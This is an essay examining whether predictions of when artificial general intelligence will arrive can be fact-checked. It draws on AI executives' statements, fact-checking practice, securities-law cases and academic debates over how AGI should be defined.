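# Can predictions of when AGI will arrive be fact-checked?

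## What a claim about AGI's arrival says, and which parts can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a small and unfashionable group of researchers championed it in the 1990s. The heads of large AI companies now say publicly that it may be only a few years away. Barfield (2025) notes in *Startups and academics clash* that such statements help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware. People outside the companies therefore have good reason to ask whether the statements are true.

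A timeline claim is a statement about when AGI, or some other level of AI capability, will arrive. Fact-checkers usually compare statements with the record of what has happened, and there is no record yet for the 2030s. But a timeline claim contains several assertions, and some of them are about the present.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates the Charter to 2018. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this definition into two requirements, breadth and autonomy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster lacks breadth, while a system that can draft any document only when a person directs each step lacks autonomy. Other definitions differ, even within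 OpenAI. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or its value.

### What "within a decade" leaves open

Two people could both accept the claim "AGI will arrive within a decade" and still expect quite different things.

People who predict when AGI will arrive may not have the same event in mind. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His statement is not a prediction under his own definition, though it would be a bold claim under the Charter's. Many forecasters predict a different milestone. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a chance somewhat under 50 per cent that 2027 will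 bring AI able to automate AI research fully. Reading that as a forecast of AGI would attach the date to an event he did not name.

A prediction that AGI will arrive "within a decade" can be checked only if it has a start date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By May 2026 he was suggesting 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. All three estimates fit "within a decade", even though the far end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. If someone repeats the phrase every year without giving a date, the deadline keeps moving and the prediction can never be checked. "By the end of the decade" is a different claim, which in early 2026 left about half as much time.

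The word "will" doesn't show how sure the speaker is. It may mean near certainty or a best guess that the speaker would put at 55 per cent. Even a percentage may not express how likely the speaker thinks AGI is. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, but R&D World's account makes clear that he was describing how far the field had progressed towards it.

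It is unclear who would decide whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model met the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a reason to settle the question, because an agreement between them attached contractual consequences to AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes remarks in which Brockman said that this link was gone and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which makes its arrival hard for anyone to judge.

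With every gap filled, the sentence might run:

> As of 1 January 2026, the speaker gives a 70 per cent probability that by 31 December 2035 one AI system will outperform the median experienced worker in at least 90 per cent of the 200 occupations on a list published with this statement. The system must work from a written brief with no further human direction. Experienced workers in each occupation will compare the results without knowing which are the machine's. Five people named in the statement will rule by 30 June 2036 on whether this happened. If they cannot agree, the answer is no.

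The numbers are arbitrary, and another author could fill the gaps in other, equally sensible ways. Conference speakers don't phrase their predictions like this, but each clause rules out one way the speaker could later claim to have meant something else.

The rewritten sentence is a forecast, a prediction with a probability attached. The conditions about briefs, occupations and comparisons are its resolution criteria, which the forecaster writes in advance, and the panel's ruling in 2036 is its resolution. Another version could replace the occupations with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored, and name the score that counts as success. This would be easier to run but would measure something narrower than work.

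### Four claims and where they came from

Real timeline claims come nowhere near this standard, and they fall short of it in different ways.

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, a moderator reminded Hassabis that he had forecast, the year before, a 50 per cent chance of a system with all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. According to the Forum's transcript, he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", which was assent to a figure in the moderator's words. The forecast commits him to little about the outcome, since it makes AGI by the end of the decade exactly as likely as not.

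Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, set a deadline at the same meeting. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said, "We might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, and "I would say no later than next year". The "might" applies only to 2026, so his prediction for the end of 2027 could be proved false, provided that someone can define "smarter than any human".

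In March 2025, Barfield quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The outcome cannot refute this remark because it states only a possibility, which holds even if AGI arrives in 2040. A critic can only dispute that 2026 was ever a realistic possibility. At Davos, the moderator recalled Amodei making a much firmer claim in Paris, that a model would match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027. Amodei answered that the exact timing was hard to know, that he did not expect to be far off, and that he could see it taking a few years but hardly longer. That answer is closer to a deadline, although "a few years" is imprecise.

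Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". He gave no date or probability, and he was describing systems that begin to point towards AGI, not AGI itself. The headline "AI leaders say AGI is near" could fairly cover all four men's statements, but it is too vague to fact-check.

### Five things to check

A fact-checker can ask five questions about any claim about when AGI will arrive: whether the person said it, whether the present facts cited for it are right, whether the speaker believes it, whether the reasoning supports it, and whether the event occurred. Work on the first four can begin as soon as someone makes the claim, but the last has to wait for the outcome.

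Establishing what someone predicted can be difficult, as coverage of Musk's Davos remark shows. Business Today's *AI smarter than any human is coming by next year* (2026) quotes him as saying "Definitely by next year", but the transcript has "I would say no later than next year". Mint's *Elon Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence by end of 2026* (2026) replaces "might" with "will" inside quotation marks. NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026) reports him as saying that AI was already smarter than any individual human, which the transcript does not support. Transcripts can also contain errors. The Forum warns that speech-recognition software produced its transcript of the Hassabis and Amodei panel, and advises readers to check it against the audio. Hassabis's older dates are even harder to establish because news outlets disagree about what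 they were, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) observes.

People often cite benchmark scores to support a timeline claim. Astra's best-known score is 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI system in an unfamiliar game without instructions and measures how well it works out what to do. The score is genuine, but it depends on the set-up. Business Standard explains that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained it with software that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The same model scored 62.7 per cent under the standard procedure, which discards that reasoning after every move so that different companies' models compete on equal terms. A writer who cites only the higher score leaves out a fact that any reader could have looked up that day. Whether the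 score shows that AGI is near is a separate question, and the foundation denies that even a perfect score would prove AGI, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of researchers, in which more than three quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence of what those researchers thought about current methods, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a respondent could doubt those methods and still expect a better one soon. Some facts can be checked only with access to a company. For example, Amodei said at Davos that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves and only edit what the model produces. An outsider has to take his word for it or wait for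 someone with access to check.

Sincerity is harder to establish because nobody can inspect a belief directly, but there are grounds for suspicion. Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies have made big investments which "have to pay off". According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* recounts that Altman reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, days before Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. None of this shows that anyone was lying. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered Barfield a simpler explanation for the gap between companies and academics: people who are optimistic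 about present techniques are more likely to work where others are building on them. On that account, the executives have an interest in short timelines and also believe in them, though their sincerity would not make the forecasts accurate.

A checker can examine the reasoning behind a prediction whatever the speaker's motives. At Davos, Amodei argued that models will become good at writing code and at AI research, and that their developer will use them to build the next generation faster. Those models will be even better at the same work, so the cycle will speed up. He added that some parts of it, such as making chips and training the models, would not speed up in the same way. If the premises hold, the argument supports faster progress, but it can't give a year without an estimate of how much faster, which he acknowledged was really hard to predict. One premise can be tested well before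 any date for AGI. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from end to end, which means between July 2026 and January 2027.

Hassabis, on the same panel, questioned whether progress in coding would extend to other fields. He said a program can check code and mathematics quickly, whereas checking a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics may require an experiment, and that models still could not come up with the question or the theory themselves. He thought one or two ingredients might be missing. The two men largely agreed on how much AI had improved at coding but disagreed about how far that progress would carry over to other fields, and evidence can already bear on that disagreement.

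The last check is whether the predicted event happens. A claim can pass the other four checks and still turn out false, and a careless guess can come true. Even after the predicted date, people may disagree about whether the event has happened. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Musk then declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, something most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice. Musk had named neither a model nor a test, and no one had the authority to settle the disagreement.

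People hold broadly five views on whether claims about when AGI will arrive can be fact-checked. The first is that nobody can check a prediction before its date, because the fact does not yet exist. The second is that "AGI" is so vague that nobody will be able to establish that it has arrived, even when the date comes. The third is that a claim becomes checkable once its author fixes a test and names a judge in advance. The fourth is that checkers should score the forecaster on the many questions that have already come due, rather than the single claim. The fifth is that checkers can test the grounds for a forecast, such as trends and nearer milestones, years before the forecast itself comes due.

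## The case that a prediction cannot be fact-checked before its date

A fact-checker testing the claim that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035 has only indirect evidence, such as expert opinion and trends in test scores, because there is no record of the 2030s yet. That evidence can help her estimate how likely the event is. If she uses it to rate the claim "true" or "false", she is presenting her own forecast as a finding.

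This objection applies to careful predictions as much as to wild ones, and it doesn't make predictions meaningless. As Tow Center's *Prediction* explains, prediction lets people test their ideas against the world. But that test has to wait until the predicted date.

Predictions about AGI are harder to check than most. A checker who doubts an election forecast can at least look at how the forecaster did in earlier elections, but there are no earlier arrivals of AGI to look at. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods people use to predict when AGI will arrive, points out that experts therefore have no track record on this question, however much they know about AI systems. Their answers to surveys also change substantially with the framing of the question. A checker who consults experts therefore has no way to tell how good they are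 at this kind of prediction.

### Uscinski, Butler and Amazeen

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, the political scientists Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticized fact-checking journalists for rating predictions of events yet to occur as accurate or inaccurate, and for treating a statement containing several facts as though it contained one. They argued that both practices assume facts are unambiguous and leave no room for genuine political debate. A checker who assumes this will think a politician who disagrees with her is lying. Applied to AGI, their criticism would be that a checker who rates "AGI by 2030" false has taken a side in an ongoing debate among researchers and accused the other side of getting its facts wrong.

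Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, defended fact-checking as a whole. She objected that Uscinski and Butler had drawn their examples from outlets that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and had generalised from anecdotes without counting cases. Her own study found a high level of consistency in fact-checking. She argued that fact-checkers have an important job to do as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

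Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied to Amazeen that agreement among fact-checkers does not show they are accurate, because shared political bias would explain it as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and unverifiable claims about the future.

On predictions, Uscinski's argument is stronger than Amazeen's. Two checkers who both rate "AGI by 2030" false have probably read the same surveys and quoted the same professors, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by then. If Amazeen is right that the examples were unrepresentative, checkers may rate predictions less often than Uscinski and Butler implied, but that wouldn't show that they can rate them well. Timeline claims only partly fit the category of "unverifiable claims about the future", because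 they also include assertions about the present. Uscinski and Butler's objection to treating several facts as one is a reason to check those assertions separately.

### The sea battle and the deadline

Behind this dispute is a much older question about whether statements about the future are already true or false. In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle considered the statement that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If it is already true, it seems that nothing anyone does tonight can prevent the battle, and if it is already false, nothing can bring the battle about. On the usual reading, Aristotle avoided this conclusion by holding that the statement is not yet true or false, although it is certain that there will either be a battle or not. Many later philosophers have thought this unnecessary. In their view, the statement is true today if the fleets do fight tomorrow, but its truth doesn't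 force them to fight, because it depends on what they do. A fact-checker doesn't have to choose between these views. Either a prediction about AGI in 2035 is not yet true or false, or its truth depends on events that she cannot observe yet.

The deadline creates another difficulty because the verdicts "true" and "false" become possible at different times. Suppose everyone has agreed on a test for AGI, and the claim is that AGI will arrive by 31 December 2035. If a system passes in March 2031, a checker can rule the claim true that day. If no system has passed by December 2034, she still cannot rule it false, because a year remains. The opposite claim, that AGI will *not* arrive by that date, can be ruled false as soon as a system passes, but it cannot be confirmed until the end of 2035.

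Scoring predictions before their deadline can mislead. Suppose a newspaper collects a hundred claims, half saying that AGI will arrive by 2035 and half saying that it won't, and publishes an interim tally in 2031. The tally will be empty unless AGI has already arrived, in which case everyone who predicted it will be right and everyone who denied it will be wrong. Those are the only possible results before the deadline, so a perfect score for the people who predicted AGI would not show that they had been better forecasters.

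Each year that passes without AGI makes the prediction less likely to come true. Suppose a speaker gives a 70 per cent probability to AGI within ten years and spreads it evenly, at seven percentage points a year. After five years without AGI, 35 points of her original probability remain for the second half of the decade, against 30 for AGI arriving later or never. Her probability should now be 35 divided by 65, or about 54 per cent. After nine years it should be 7 divided by 37, or about 19 per cent. At that point a checker can fairly report that the prediction looks much weaker than it did, but not that it has failed.

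### What fact-checkers do with predictions

Some fact-checking organisations have written rules for choosing claims that exclude all predictions. FactCheckNI, which checks claims in Northern Ireland, says it could check a claim that cross-border trade had risen by 100 per cent over the last two years, for example, but will not check a claim that it will rise by 100 per cent over the next two, because "We can't check the future".

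*Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), published by the American site's editor, contains no such explicit ban. PolitiFact's staff ask whether a statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable". A pure prediction fails that test, although one that relies on a present fact might pass. The staff also put the burden of proof on the speaker, and they base each ruling on the information available when the person spoke. If PolitiFact rated a prediction by this last rule, it would be judging the speaker's grounds, and the outcome could not change the rating.

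A statement about the future can rest on a verifiable fact. In September 2009 Barack Obama said, "Mathematically, the White Sox can still get in the playoffs", and PolitiFact rated this true. Anyone could confirm it from the league table and the list of remaining games. The White Sox, a Chicago baseball team, then missed the playoffs, but the ruling was still correct because Obama had said only that they could get in. Amodei's remark that AGI "could come as early as 2026" is also a claim about what is possible, but a checker has no comparable data to test it against.

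PolitiFact handles campaign promises separately, following each one over time and reporting its current status. This suits a statement about the future better than a single verdict on the day it is made.

The British charity Full Fact used a different scheme when it helped to build software that picks out checkable sentences from television subtitles. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) reports that eighty volunteers sorted sentences from political programmes into seven types, one of which was "prediction". The instructions gave as an example a sentence reporting that the IFS, a research institute, expected school funding to have fallen by 5 per cent in real terms by 2019. A majority of the volunteers agreed on the type of 4,080 sentences, and 181 of those were predictions.

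The software needed a simpler division into claims and non-claims, and the team considered two. The narrow version counted only statements about past or present quantities as claims and dropped predictions from the data. The broad version also counted predictions, statements about causes and correlations, and statements about laws. The volunteers agreed with each other more under the narrow version (0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) than under the broad one (0.53). The team chose the broad version anyway, because the fact-checkers minded missing a claim more than having to discard a few extra sentences.

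Adler and Boscaini-Gilroy (2019), in *Real-time Claim Detection from News Articles and Retrieval of Semantically-Similar Factchecks*, built on this scheme at Logically, a company that gathers news, but made the opposite choice and filtered predictions out. They adopted Full Fact's definition of a claim as a statement about the world that can be checked, and reasoned that nobody can fully check the substance of a prediction until after the event. They also needed to be selective because most sentences in their news articles were claims of some kind.

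The two teams disagree less than it seems. Full Fact's software selects sentences for a person to review, and that person can find out whether the institute made the school-funding projection and what it assumed about government policy, without having to determine what school funding would be in 2019. The word "fully" in Logically's explanation allows for the same partial check.

### A vaccine by the end of the year

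In May 2020 NBC News fact-checked President Trump's prediction that the United States would have a coronavirus vaccine by the end of the year. He had made it several times, including at a White House event on 15 May, according to Good Morning America. NBC reported that experts thought a vaccine for the public was still at least 12 to 18 months away and that anything faster would be a medical miracle.

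The experts were more guarded than that summary. Paul Offit, who helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, thought people might be getting vaccinated by the middle or end of 2021, but added that the effort was unprecedented and so "it's hard to predict". Walter Orenstein of Emory University used the word "miracle" but accepted that a vaccine in under a year was technically possible. Moncef Slaoui, whom Trump had just chosen to help lead the vaccine programme, called the president's date very credible and extremely challenging. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease expert, had named January 2021 as the earliest date. That is hard to reconcile with "at least 12 to 18 months", which meant May 2021 at the soonest, counting from the day of the article.

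American regulators authorised the first vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, and vaccinations began within days. Gurwinder's *Fact-Checking the Fact-Checkers*, an essay hostile to the whole industry, cites the episode as an example of fact-checkers choosing experts who share their opinions and then getting it wrong. The charge is partly fair, because a reader who took the article as a ruling against Trump's prediction would have expected the wrong outcome. But Gurwinder leaves out the article's hedges, and the fact that an event happened doesn't show that experts who called it unlikely misjudged the odds.

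Whether the prediction came true is also less clear than he suggests, because nobody had settled what "a vaccine" meant. At the same White House event, according to HuffPost, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, promised "a vaccine at scale" by the end of the year. Trump was right about the first injections, but only about one American in a hundred had received a dose by then, so the administration's larger promise failed. Regulators did not grant a full licence until August 2021, fifteen months after the NBC article and well inside the experts' range. All three experts NBC interviewed had expected emergency use to come before a licence, so people could have drawn the distinction at the time.

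In August 2020 Trump suggested that a vaccine might be ready around 3 November, the day of the presidential election. CNN's *Fact Check* (2020) examined the claim. No vaccine was ready by that date, and the authorisation came five and a half weeks later, in December. A fact-checker working in August had no record from which to establish that a vaccine would be authorised in December but not by early November. She could have reported which trials were under way and when their results were due.

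### An automated verdict on AGI before 2030

At least one fact-checker has already ruled on a prediction of when AGI will arrive. Lenz, an automated claim-checking website, has two AI systems argue for and against a claim, then has three reviewers assess the logic, context and sources. In March 2026 it published *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) will be achieved before the year 2030*, which rated that claim "Mixed" overall. All three reviewers gave it five out of ten.

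Lenz bases its verdict mainly on two figures: 18 per cent of surveyed AI researchers predicted AGI by 2030, and forecasters gave on average a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029. It takes the second figure from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. Lenz concludes that "will be achieved" overstates the evidence. It adds that people disagree about what AGI is, and that company heads with money at stake made many of the most optimistic predictions.

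The first number is a share of people and the second is a probability. If 18 per cent of researchers expect AGI by 2030, that does not make the chance of AGI by then 18 per cent, because the others may still think it quite possible. The 80,000 Hours review also notes that AI researchers in earlier surveys tended to expect particular achievements later than they came. Lenz does not mention this, though it directly affects how much weight such surveys deserve.

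The survey is hard to trace. Lenz lists it first among 24 sources as "Forecasting AGI Timelines: A Survey of 200 AI Researchers", a preprint dated 15 January 2025, and gives no authors. Searches of the web and the preprint server that Lenz names did not turn up a paper with that title. It may exist under another name, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which appeared a month after the verdict, does not include it among the major surveys in the field. The date is also odd, because Lenz describes a survey carried out in 2025, which would have left two weeks to question 200 people and write up the answers. The reviewer responsible for source quality still placed this paper among the most reliable evidence, but did notice that another entry, "LLM Background Knowledge", was not a source that anyone could look up.

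Even with perfect sources, "Mixed" would be a strange rating for a prediction. Lenz objects that the speaker turned a 25 per cent chance into a certainty. But on the same figures, someone who flatly said that AGI will *not* be achieved before 2030 would be turning a 75 per cent chance into a certainty. By that reasoning both claims overstate the evidence, although exactly one of them will turn out true. So the rating is a judgement of the speaker's confidence, which is useful but would have been clearer if labelled that way. The rating also goes out of date quickly. Since March, Hassabis has brought his estimate forward and Brockman has told reporters that he believes OpenAI has reached AGI.

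### Checking what the speaker believes and knows

Critics of this view concede that the outcome cannot be checked yet, but they point out that someone who makes a prediction also implies that she believes it and has some basis for it. Both of these implied claims are about the present, and American courts examine them when investors allege that a company misled them. The Supreme Court set out how to do so in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

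Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. When it sold shares to the public, it wrote that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks, and investors sued because, in their view, the statement had turned out to be wrong. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves mistaken. But a company can still be liable if it does not actually hold the opinion, or if the opinion includes a false fact, as when a manufacturer says it believes its televisions are the best because they contain a patented technology, and they don't contain it. It can also be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion and the omission would mislead a reasonable reader. Justice Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without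 having consulted a lawyer. A company need not disclose every doubt, however, and leaving out one junior lawyer's disagreement would not necessarily make the opinion misleading.

The Omnicare statement was an opinion about existing contracts, and Congress had already given forecasts more protection than that. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, which include plans and projections. A company can rely on it if it accompanied the forecast with meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, whatever the speaker privately believed. Without such warnings, investors must still show that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

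Tesla has tested these rules twice. In 2017 the company and Musk talked of building 5,000 cars a week, and investors sued when production fell behind. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Friedman v. Tesla* (Collins, 2021). The law firm Davis Polk explains in *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* that the safe harbor can cover an aspiration even when it rests on assumptions about present facts, provided the warnings are adequate. Factory staff had told Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but internal disagreement does not by itself prove an intent to deceive.

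The second case is closer to AGI because it concerned when a technology would arrive. According to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*, an investor sued in February 2023, and two Oakland County retirement funds later became the lead plaintiffs. They alleged that Musk and others had made false statements about autonomous driving between 2019 and 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises* (2024), the allegation was that Tesla had falsely promised it was close to delivering technology that would drive more safely than people do.

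Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the suit in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reported that most of the statements were protected by the safe harbor, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk and the others made them. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025, finding that the investors had not identified any false statement they could sue over (Perera, *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, 2025). In January 2026 the same judges refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026).

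Tesla's victory does not show that Musk's dates were sincere or well founded. The judges ruled on whether the investors had alleged enough to go to trial, and the 1995 Act generally keeps investors from demanding a company's internal documents until a court finds that they have. A journalist checking a timeline claim has even less power, since she can never compel anyone to hand over an email. She can check whether the speaker gives a different date in private or cites a false reason for the prediction, but often she will find neither and will have to leave the question of sincerity open.

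AI companies could nonetheless face this test over AGI, because Congress left initial public offerings out of the safe harbor. Suppose an AI company wrote in its IPO prospectus that it believed AGI was three years away. Under *Omnicare*, investors could not win just because AGI had not arrived on time. They might win by proving that the directors never believed the date, or that the company had hidden an internal study that put AGI ten years off. A court could decide either point before the three years were up.

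## The case that AGI is too vague to be found to have arrived

A prediction about whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035 can be checked then only if people can tell whether AGI exists. Some researchers doubt they will be able to. They expect that a company will announce it has built AGI, critics will deny it, and no fact will settle the dispute.

### Why nobody may notice the arrival

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in May 2025, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed world politics almost at once. They argued that no particular level of AI ability has special significance, so there will be nothing to observe when a system reaches AGI. They also argued that the economic effects will take decades,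 as they did with electricity, because firms first have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise.

Abilities also grow unevenly. OpenAI had just released o3, a model that searches the web and uses other software while it reasons. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI and Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that these people had different kinds of work in mind, since the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies by field. They asked readers to imagine a much more competent system with the same design. Language models play chess poorly, but this system would be superhuman at it because it would download a chess program. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still be unable to learn a new skill from experience without retraining.

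In their view, every kind of definition has a flaw. Some definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, depend on what AI does in the world, which no laboratory test can establish. For example, an AI system could not do a medical researcher's whole job, however able it was, because society won't let it run large medical experiments on people. Other definitions require a system to understand, reason or plan as people do, but observers can't easily see whether it does. Most definitions rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

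Part of this argument concerns whether AGI matters, which is separate from whether anyone can check for it. A city's population can pass a million on a day when nothing else changes, and statisticians can still establish that it did. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that people can only meaningfully judge a system to be AGI in retrospect, which is a weaker claim than that they never can. Labour statistics might one day show that machines do most paid work better than people. But if adoption takes decades, judges might not be able to rule on a prediction for 2035 until the 2050s. By then people would have moved into new jobs, and the judges would have to decide whether to count the work people did in 2035 or the work of their own time.

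### Four definitions and what each requires

To apply the definition in OpenAI's Charter, a judge would have to decide whether "most economically valuable work" means most tasks, hours or wages, and whether the machine must beat an average worker or the best one. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the phrase also contains a value judgement, because wages, regulation and institutions all affect which work counts as valuable. She found OpenAI's other wording, "generally smarter than humans", no easier to measure, because it doesn't specify which humans, tasks or tools. Reporters also confuse the two wordings, as when The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes the "smarter" version to the Charter.

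Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid in their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*. The grid separates the breadth of a system's abilities from how well it performs, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It is "emerging" if it is at least as good as an unskilled person, "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile, with two levels above that. The researchers rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI and said that no public system was yet competent, the level they thought closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

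*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 just under 60, and AGI requires 100. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The breakdown matters because a system with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would total 90 per cent, and so would one that scored 90 per cent on every ability.

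Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it like this:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, which may be a person or a program, and V is its expected total reward in environment μ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another carries about a thousandth of the weight. Nobody can calculate K in general, so researchers can only approximate the score. The formula can rank a chess program below a person, but it doesn't set a score that counts as AGI. Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, which does supply thresholds.

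### The Nature essay and its critics

In February 2026, *Nature* published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, gives its title as "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear".

According to an account by Erika Johnson for the university, they first argued that people are wrong to require a generally intelligent machine to be perfect, master every field, work as a human brain does or surpass humans. They then ranked the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They judged that the leading language models had reached the first two. In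 a 2025 Turing test, in which judges converse by text and guess who is human, the judges picked the model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time.

Chen and his colleagues accepted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. In passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they replied that people recognise clear cases without one: humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. They also pointed out that we infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and argued that we should judge machines the same way.

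Several philosophers objected in the comments on the Daily Nous article. Daniel Story thought the essay changed its definition partway through. It begins with a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but when critics say that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, its reply is that they are biased towards humans, even though a definition based on human tasks already has that bias. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar slip between "general intelligence" and "Artificial General Intelligence". The two phrases may not mean the same thing, so evidence for one may not establish the other.

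Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. A large enough look-up table could answer any typed question, he argued, but nobody would call it intelligent, so how a system produces its answers is evidence too. Vannacci wrote in a letter to Nature that language models and the human mind are not comparable black boxes, because people designed the models and know their operating principles, whereas nobody fully understands the mechanisms of the mind. But engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how it arrives at an answer, and Bergen, one of the essay's four authors, says that researchers do not understand why their systems succeed.

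Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also replied in Nature, and Marcus published a longer version as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argued that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and his colleagues could declare success only by redefining the term. Benchmarks test narrow skills, and companies increasingly train their models on the tests themselves or on similar material. Their reply cites medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after small changes to the cases.

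They also argued that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or sparse, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still tended to give confident ratings.

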